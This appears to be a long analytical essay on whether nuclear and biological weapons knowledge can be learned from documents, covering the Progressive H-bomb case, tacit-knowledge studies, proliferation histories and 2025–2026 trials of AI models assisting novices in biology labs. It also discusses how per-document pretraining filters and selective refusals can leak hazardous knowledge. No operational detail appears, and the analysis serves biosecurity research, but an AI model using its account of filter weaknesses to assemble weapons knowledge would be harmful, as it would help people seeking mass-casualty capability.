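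Morland's method was closer to detective work than to physics. He was trying to find out what American designers had done, and he treated whatever people said, showed him or printed as evidence. DeVolpi and his three co-authors, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who had no classified knowledge of hydrogen bombs, reviewed his draft and corrected some errors. They could tell which of his ideas fitted the laws of physics, but not how closely his diagrams resembled a real weapon. The draft had no numbers, and they thought that building a weapon from it would take a large, technologically advanced nation and billions of dollars.

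In February 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. The department replied that much of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government went to court. On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed passages, to his knowledge the first such order in American history. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war.

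### Whether the secret was already public

Both sides filed sworn statements from scientists. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb, stated for the government that the article's main ideas were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne, pointed for the defence to published sources, including an article by Bethe. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably reach the same ideas. They admitted that a couple of the ideas had been new to them, but they had never tried to work out how to make such a weapon.

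In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Warren found that Morland's article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He accepted that other parts had already appeared in scattered sources, but argued that collecting them took skill, because Morland had to recognise what was relevant and either ask the right questions or guess well. Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but that it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches.

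Warren supported this with two stories from physics. In the first, the British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the energy of the first nuclear explosion, which was secret, from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Theory relates the energy of a blast to how fast it spreads through air, so he needed only a picture with a known scale and time. In the second, French physicists of the late 1930s left an elementary consideration out of their equation for a chain reaction, and for about a year no nuclear physicist noticed, although they had everything they needed to do so.

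Bethe then argued the matter privately with Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore who became the main witness for the defence. Their letters, published as *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002), contain the most careful argument in the case about what a reader could infer from public hints. Kidder had sent Bethe a set of published articles that he believed gave the secret away. Bethe went through them one at a time and found each nearly harmless. One described the relevant physics but never mentioned bombs, and another connected that field of research with bombs but left out the idea. Bethe conceded that a reader who put the two together might get it, but he thought the reader would have to be very astute, and he added that the most creative scientists don't usually read very much.

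Kidder replied that a government that wanted the weapon would set up a competent group to search the literature systematically, perhaps by computer, rather than depend on a chance reader. The group would be sure to find the articles, especially since they discussed material described as classified, and to draw the conclusion once it had them side by side. Bethe agreed that the difference between them was that he had judged the articles separately, while Kidder had judged them as a collection.

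To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a casual reader has a one-in-ten chance of coming across both articles, and a reader who has both has a one-in-ten chance of connecting them. Then one casual reader in a hundred gets the secret, which is roughly how Bethe saw it. Among a hundred such readers working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A group that searches systematically is certain to find both articles, so if ten members work independently, each with the same one-in-ten chance of connecting them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

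Pretraining filters that judge documents one at a time share the weakness in Bethe's method. Each article would look acceptable on its own, so both would reach the model. Bethe's reassurance that scientists seldom read widely doesn't apply to a model trained on much of what is in print. The model would still have to connect the two articles, and experts can miss such connections. Bethe and his wartime colleagues knew of a closely related physical effect, but it didn't give any of them the idea.

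Bethe also pointed to France, which he said took ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, despite having excellent physicists and a strong desire to build one. (The gap was closer to eight years, because France first tested an atomic bomb in 1960, not in 1958 as he wrote.) The French had known all along that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so knowing this was not enough for them to develop one quickly. Kidder answered that technical, scientific or political obstacles might explain the delay equally well. In a last handwritten note, Bethe still disagreed about France but conceded the point on two of the articles. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but the note is too short to be sure Bethe meant that.

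### Why the government dropped the case

The injunction held for about six months while more of the secret came out elsewhere. Argonne physicists sent Senator John Glenn a letter listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to do the same. Because the secret was now public, the government dropped its case. The appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October 1979 without deciding whether born secrecy was constitutional, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

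By suing, the government also gave Morland a way to tell whether he was right. Until then, his reviewers could say only that his account was plausible. Kidder complained that officials had been quick to confirm it in public statements, and that this would encourage other countries to look for the secret themselves. He also thought some of the confirmation was misleading. One government expert had sworn that the article described the basic concepts of American hydrogen bombs in some detail, but Kidder thought the article got one principle right and was otherwise more likely to mislead a designer than to help.

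A company that restricts what its model tells people could make the same mistake. If the model freely discusses the rest of a field but refuses to discuss one idea, a user who has already guessed that idea learns that it matters.

### How much of each result was derivation

The Nth Country Experiment is the better evidence that people can derive weapons knowledge. Its subjects started without secret information, worked under written rules and produced a complete design, which was judged by a laboratory well qualified to do so. They probably succeeded because so much of the problem was physics. Bethe said that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secret, but that with the hydrogen bomb "we have a real secret to protect".

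But the experiment tested whether physicists could work from the open literature, which gave them much more to start from than general science would. Livermore never tried a second team that had textbooks but none of the specialised measurements published since 1945, so nobody knows how far Dobson and Selden would have got without those measurements. A pretraining filter could remove many of them while leaving the textbooks in place. There was also only one team, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a team would fail.

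Morland derived very little. He mostly found historical facts that had to be learned, since physics doesn't determine which of several possible designs the United States chose. Warren noted that public information suggested a number of designs but nowhere identified the right one. A filter should work best on facts like these, provided it catches the hints. Morland's case suggests this is hard when the hints are spread over encyclopedias, trade magazines, congressional debates and factory tours, and few of them look dangerous alone.

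The evidence is mixed on whether outsiders could derive the underlying principle of the hydrogen bomb, as distinct from the American choice of design. A 1977 letter in the Bethe–Kidder correspondence reports that German energy researchers were already discussing the principle and knew it was classified. They might have discovered it independently, but Kidder thought it probably came from a talk by a Soviet physicist the year before. The Argonne physicists had already read Morland's draft when they judged the ideas easy to deduce, and solutions tend to look obvious in hindsight. The principle seems to have been hard to think of but easy to follow once someone had pointed it out. A single hint can save years of work on such an idea, so a filter that lets one through may achieve almost nothing.

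Even a team that knew the principle would have had to find out whether its own design worked. Dobson and Selden thought their atomic bomb design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Kidder likewise told Bethe that a reliable hydrogen bomb would take an unpredictable number of nuclear tests. Unless simulation can replace those tests, a team could not develop a reliable hydrogen bomb through reading and reasoning alone.

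## Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

Dobson and Selden only had to design a bomb on paper. Building a weapon also takes workshop and laboratory skill, and people who study weapons programmes disagree about how much the lack of that skill holds newcomers back. If it holds them back a great deal, a newcomer with an AI model trained on everything in print would still lack important skills. Much of this debate goes back to a study of the laser, a harmless device.

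### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to copy it. He had an unusually clear test of whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge, because its laser either worked or didn't.

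Collins spoke to nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had sent or received staff. The person they learned from also had to have built one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made the laser, and both failed.

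In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what the articles left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor mounted close to the electrode in a metal frame, and would have built a similar frame.

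That knowledge can be stated in one sentence, and it was tacit only because nobody had realised that the length of the wire mattered. Builders also worried about things that turned out not to matter. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

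Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and their scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was never enough for anyone else to build the device.

Details that people overlooked or withheld can be published later, so a language model could eventually learn them, but practised manual skill is harder to convey in print. Within a few years of the TEA laser's announcement, for example, an unusually thorough article on it gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory that decided to follow the article still began by telephoning its authors.

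Collins chose the TEA laser partly because it suited his argument. The field was new, so few people had learned the necessary skills as students, and the work was experimental. He also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a more extreme case, in which Russian researchers measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after it is set ringing. Mounting the crystal without damping the vibration takes skill. Western groups failed to repeat the result for about twenty years, which Collins attributes partly to missing tacit knowledge.

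### What weapon designers said about judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. MacKenzie reprinted the article with light changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

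"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the knowledge will always exist. It accepts that explicit knowledge survives in libraries, but argues that a skill disappears with the last people who have it unless they teach somebody. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves to chip flint tools, for example, but they can only guess whether they do it as Stone Age people did. If nuclear weapons depend on skill, then after a break of perhaps two generations a country would still have the diagrams but would have to relearn how to turn them into weapons.

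The argument therefore depends on how much skill nuclear weapons require. MacKenzie and Spinardi began with the wartime project, whose physicists had badly underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the Los Alamos laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physics had been fairly well understood from the start, and most of the extra work was engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this is only weak evidence for tacit knowledge, because the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.

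Sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. They said that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics and had to be corrected against test explosions. Sometimes nobody knew why a program had given the right answer. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25% of it.

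The designers said that knowing which parts of a computer program to trust took judgement. Newcomers acquired it by working alongside senior colleagues. A physicist with a relevant background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but found he couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

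Production also took judgement, because specifications never covered everything and factory workers learned to fill the gaps. Someone had to decide, for example, whether a small scratch on a part mattered. Designers at the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each type of weapon.

Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to say that their work depended on experience with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider this possible bias and point out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to play it down. A bigger problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with narrow margins for error. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, so the interviews are weaker evidence about a newcomer who would settle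 for something crude.

### What the spread of nuclear weapons suggests

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected don't show that countries with a good description of a working bomb copied it much faster than the Americans had invented it. Such countries should have been able to do so if documents were enough.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | What its designers had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
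| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Published physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description of an American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Probably a design of their own |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and some leftover data |

The Soviet designers set out to copy the American bomb because Stalin gave the project top priority and copying looked safer than using their own design. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for seventy people to staff the first design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. According to Khariton, the stolen information hardly reduced the experimental work, since his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

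Britain also tried to copy the American bomb. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American effort. In 1944 planners expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and the bomb it built differed from the American one. Pakistan seems to have had a similar experience. American officials say that China gave it a tested design, but one reportedly remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and Pakistan still needed several years to make use of it.

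Even a second laboratory in the same country had trouble. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's written records, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the test tower standing. Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, though, so the failures may have come as much from an untried idea as from a lack of skill.

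Other evidence suggests that tacit knowledge matters less. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if success depends on skill that only insiders can pass on. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also did so faster than the Americans, who took seven years. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter less for developing hydrogen bombs than for developing atomic bombs.

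The table also can't show how many years of delay a lack of skill caused. Every programme in it had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Governments also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb. In Britain, other parts of the state were slow to release skilled staff. The dates fit both the view that copying takes much of the work of inventing and the view that factories and budgets explain most of the delay.

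### Whether nuclear weapons could be forgotten

The strong version of the uninvention thesis is that relearning a lost skill would be as hard as developing it the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why it should be easier, but they admitted that reinventors would have some advantages. People in later programmes know roughly how hard the task is. The Soviet team, for example, did not need to pursue as many approaches at once as the Americans had. Some of the relevant skills also survive outside weapons laboratories, in civilian nuclear power and the rest of the arms industry.

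Carrigan's history of nuclear recruitment suggests that this second advantage is large. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. No mass departure followed, yet several countries went on building weapons programmes. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They trained their own scientists and, early on, sent some of them to foreign laboratories that did peaceful nuclear research. Five laboratory heads from South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them in the early 1990s, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. At least one of them later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board.

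Countries can therefore develop much of the skill from neighbouring fields, without a teacher who has made a weapon. The TEA laser was different, because only someone who had built one could teach others to do so. The difference may reflect scale, since a government that badly wants a bomb can keep paying until its staff work out what they were missing, whereas a university group with a small grant gives up on a laser that won't work.

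Dennis takes roughly this position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. He expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but not to stop, so he calls the lack of it a "show slower". He values the delay because it gives other governments time to notice the programme and respond. He also mentions an exception to Carrigan's pattern, a report that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill.

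The Nth Country Experiment supports the sceptics on design, since its physicists produced a plausible design without a teacher. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their work, concedes that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and says that South Africa did this to some extent. Iraq, by contrast, bought a great deal of equipment before the 1991 Gulf War, needed time to learn to use it, and still had no weapon when the war ended.

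The thesis also matters for disarmament, because countries that gave up their weapons might hope to deter one another with the ability to rebuild them. *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes an analyst named Ford, who warns that designing such weapons can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions. That seems more realistic than the original thesis, because skills fade when the organisations that use them close, so their loss is hard to separate from the loss of materials and institutions.

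No country has yet stopped weapons design work for two generations. The United States has gone part of the way by not carrying out a nuclear test since 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories trying to train new scientists to maintain weapons they cannot test. Even replacing an epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten the design teams, because they were unsure whether the weapon would still work. But the laboratories stayed open and worked hard to preserve their knowledge, so their experience shows how a programme loses confidence in its weapons more than how it forgets to make them.

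### Fogbank

In one well-documented case, an American weapons programme forgot how to make a classified material code-named Fogbank. Its factories had last made the material in the 1980s, and the government discovered the loss in the 2000s, when it needed more to refurbish an old type of warhead.

In a 2009 report on the refurbishment programme, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained that the agency responsible had kept few records of the original process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The auditors put the resulting cost overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. They considered this a management failure because the agency had known beforehand that making Fogbank was one of the main risks to the schedule.

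Los Alamos published its own account the same year. Engineers had rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the product was not always good enough. They eventually traced the problem to something that had affected the original material without its makers knowing, so it was missing from the records. The length of the laser's wire had gone unrecorded for the same reason.

Fogbank shows that a rich and experienced organisation can lose a skill in about twenty years and then recover it at a cost that is small by the standards of weapons programmes. The engineers who recovered the skill came to understand the process better than the people who had first used it, and they could write down what their predecessors had never noticed. Relearning the process therefore turned some tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, which someone could in principle leak or publish.

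### Biological and chemical programmes

Nuclear programmes need large factories however skilled their staff are, so a lack of skill is seldom their only obstacle. Biological and chemical programmes need less equipment, but most researchers who have interviewed people from past programmes disagree with the common assumption among commentators that anyone with the right documents could run one.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists to compare several state programmes with a terrorist group's. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over about two decades but achieved less than that effort might suggest. The Iraqi programme was much smaller and achieved much less. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes these results largely to how the programmes organised their work. Scientists develop skill by discussing what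 went wrong with one another, which requires stable teams. A secret programme tends to divide its staff into groups that are not allowed to talk to one another. Political leaders can also do harm by demanding quick results, which encourages managers to hide failures.

Kathleen Vogel reaches similar conclusions in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, published in 2013. One of her cases is a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan that was supposed to take over a process already in use elsewhere. The plant had the written procedures, but specialists from older plants had to move there, and even then the staff took years to adapt the process to the site. Vogel criticises threat assessments that count equipment and publications and assume the capability follows. She wants analysts to ask as well who had worked with whom, and for how long.

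Like the British bomb project, the Soviet plant had documents and experienced people, which is more than an outsider would have, and still needed years. But both were trying to meet a scale or standard set by a government. A terrorist group might accept far less, so these histories probably overstate the skill it would need.

The best evidence on terrorists concerns Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that killed about twenty people in two attacks with a nerve agent in 1994 and 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a study published by the Center for a New American Security in 2011. The group had plenty of money, members with scientific degrees, and several years in which the police largely left it alone. Its biological programme started before its chemical one and ran alongside it but, as far as anyone knows, never killed anybody.

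This contrast is useful because the two programmes shared a leader, a source of money and a culture of secrecy. Bad management held back both, so it can't easily explain why only one succeeded. Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible than biological ones for a group like this. But the chemist who led the chemical work was well suited to it, while the head of the biological programme had trained in a different branch of biology from the one he mostly needed. With only one lead scientist in each programme, nobody can separate the difficulty of the subject from the ability of the person.

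Danzig and colleagues also found that the group's strict hierarchy both helped and hindered its weapons work. Its leader could start and fund a weapons programme without persuading anybody, but his followers were poorly placed to tell him that something wasn't working. The group carried on despite repeated accidents and failures. Such persistence partly substitutes for skill, as it did for governments, though the group had far less time and far fewer people.

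### Buying skill in a box

These histories all describe the past, and skills that were once rare can become ordinary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard laboratory method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into machines, and a laboratory now buys one and trains its staff to use it. Similarly, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator, in the 1930s usually had to hire somebody who had learned to build them at Berkeley, where they were invented. Today a company can buy an accelerator for industrial use.

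Writers on biosecurity use the term *deskilling* for changes that reduce the skill a technique requires. In a 2009 article, Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr argued that synthetic biology aims to deskill biology by turning it into engineering with standard parts. As kits replace steps that used to take practice and companies do specialised work to order, earlier programmes become a poorer guide to how much skill a newcomer needs. Automated laboratories could reduce the skill needed further.

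MacKenzie and Spinardi took seriously the argument that bought equipment could replace skill in making nuclear weapons. By the 1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and a machine could quickly do work that had once kept rooms of people busy with mechanical calculators. But they saw Iraq as a test of the argument and concluded that skill is still needed, because somebody has to choose the machine, keep it running and notice when its results are wrong. They also found that American weapons factories still depended partly on skilled machinists, even with computer-controlled machine tools.

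How much a kit helps depends on how easily the user can find mistakes. Suppose a harmless laboratory task has ten steps, and a novice gets each step right half the time. If she learns only at the end whether everything worked, her chance of success on any one attempt is

> (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

so she needs about a thousand attempts on average. A kit that makes five of the steps foolproof raises her chance to 1 in 32. That is an enormous improvement, although she will still usually fail. Now suppose that she can check each step before going on to the next. Without the kit she needs about twenty tries in all, two for each step. With it she needs about fifteen, so it hardly matters.

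An adviser who can tell the novice which step went wrong moves her from the first situation towards the second, and may help her more than the kit does. In Collins's study, visits to a working laser often did this. But the adviser must be able to recognise a mistake, and the builders of the first lasers often couldn't.

Critics doubt that deskilling has gone as far as its advocates expect. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris argued in 2014 that claims about how easy synthetic biology has become rest more on the field's ambitions than on what people can do in laboratories. Deskilling also depends partly on commercial demand. Manufacturers made PCR easy because thousands of laboratories wanted it, but an unusual task without such a market may stay difficult for much longer. It can still get easier if it shares steps with a common task.

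Deskilling also shifts the need for knowledge from the user to the supplier. A customer can order a finished component without knowing how to make it, but the supplier can ask questions or refuse the order. A developer worried about what a filtered model's users can do therefore has to consider what they can buy as well as what they can read.

### What interviews and archives cannot show

Nearly everyone who has studied weapons programmes closely reports that documents were not enough. This agreement is impressive, but we can't tell from the histories how much of the difficulty came from missing skill, because most of the programmes that failed or ran late also suffered from secrecy, bad management or a lack of equipment. Iraq's nuclear programme ended in a war. Collins had a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, because the scientists he studied were hiding information from one another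 as well as struggling to express it.

The cause of a delay is particularly hard to identify because tacit knowledge leaves few traces. An archive may show that a team spent three years on a problem without showing whether it lacked practical skill, published data or a competent manager. MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion is tentative because, as they note, historians of the early nuclear programmes were not asking this question. Interviews help, but people who learned a skill long ago may not remember what they found hard. They may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate the difficulty.

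The set of known cases is also incomplete. Researchers can study programmes that governments have acknowledged, that inspectors have uncovered or whose members were imprisoned. A small group that gave up after a month would probably leave no record, and neither would one that quietly succeeded and never used what it made. Nobody knows which is more common, so the known cases could make weapons look easier to make than they are, by leaving out failures, or harder, by leaving out successes.

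Finally, nearly all these people worked without the help now available to a novice. They could not film a failed attempt and send it to an expert, or describe the result to a language model and ask what had gone wrong. To measure how much such help improves results, researchers would have to give similar people the same equipment and task, and vary only the help.

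## Laboratory trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, a non-profit research group called Active Site had 153 beginners attempt the same tasks in the same laboratory, and let a randomly chosen half use AI models. Both groups had the internet, so the trial measured what a model adds for someone who can already look things up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. The trial is the largest public one to test whether a model's explicit knowledge can make up for a lack of laboratory skill.

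### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They all had four hours of training in using models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups, and could then attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous questions switched off.

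The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials and a virus that does not cause disease. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find out how to achieve it. They chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and staff gave them no technical help. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

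The team had announced in advance that its main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with models did so, as did five without models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
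| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What nine successes can show

The main result is too imprecise to show that the models were useless. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have done better than the internet group. Its success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

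Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The trial can't rule out a doubling like this, because so few people succeeded in either group. The team calculated that a trial with success rates as low as those observed would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. But far fewer than 40% of the novices who used mid-2025 models completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

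The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For a task that 12% of novices complete unaided, the estimate implies that 17% would complete it with AI, though the data are compatible with anything from 9% to 31%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 86%. The team turned to this analysis because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than a planned test with the same result.

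How far people got gives clearer signs that the model helped. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 stages, and in 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the stage. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group grew cells successfully.

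Results also seem to have depended on the individual novice. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could attempt the virus task. If success at the virus task had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have completed all three core tasks. In fact, 7% and 5% did, which suggests that a few people were good at all three, though nine people are too few to be sure.

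An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate steps into one process, none of which the trial required. But a determined person could spend far more than 156 hours on the work.

### Wrong advice and missing skill

Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they were often wrong. Participants with models ordered their materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about equally often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

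SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), conclude that the models often gave bad advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle for novices. They also show that advice became more accurate between the models of mid-2025 and those of 2026. If that is right, part of the barrier in the trial was explicit knowledge that the models lacked, and newer models have gained some of it.

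The cell-growing results also suggest that a good recording may be enough to teach tacit knowledge that seems to require a teacher. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or an AI model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how an experienced person moves.

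Some participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped diagnose the problem. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that worked on the trial, points out that such a study measures the model's ability and the user's skill with it together. The trial may therefore understate how much the same models could help practised users.

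The only other public trial of this kind with a control group is much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who could use an older OpenAI model, o1, succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Observers also helped people who got stuck, and the published totals for two attempts don't add up. A model can describe a procedure well and still be wrong about the user's equipment. During preparations for the trial, another version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

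### Novices at a computer

Models help novices much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under one of these conditions. Accuracy a little more than tripled, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.

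One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure practical knowledge. Test-takers have to work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no others. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer to at most one question in 16, on average. This strict marking helps explain why experts score so low.

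Virologists who could use the internet but not AI averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI models. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models in 2026 scored between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of leading virologists. Scores from different reports may not be comparable, because many of the questions include images. *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out 172 questions with images and gives an expert score of 21% on the rest.

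The test shows that much troubleshooting knowledge can be written down, since models learned it largely from text. But the test questions describe the failed experiment in an expert's words, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice what matters and describe it before a model can help, and then has to recognise a bad answer. Even in on-screen tasks, novices did not make use of much of the models' ability. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25%.

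Models gave no advantage on one long task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper describing the relevant method. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, it suggests that some of the models' help on other tasks was explicit knowledge that a good document would have supplied equally well. A pretraining filter could remove that kind of help, provided the user can't find the document.

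### Whether skill can be put into words

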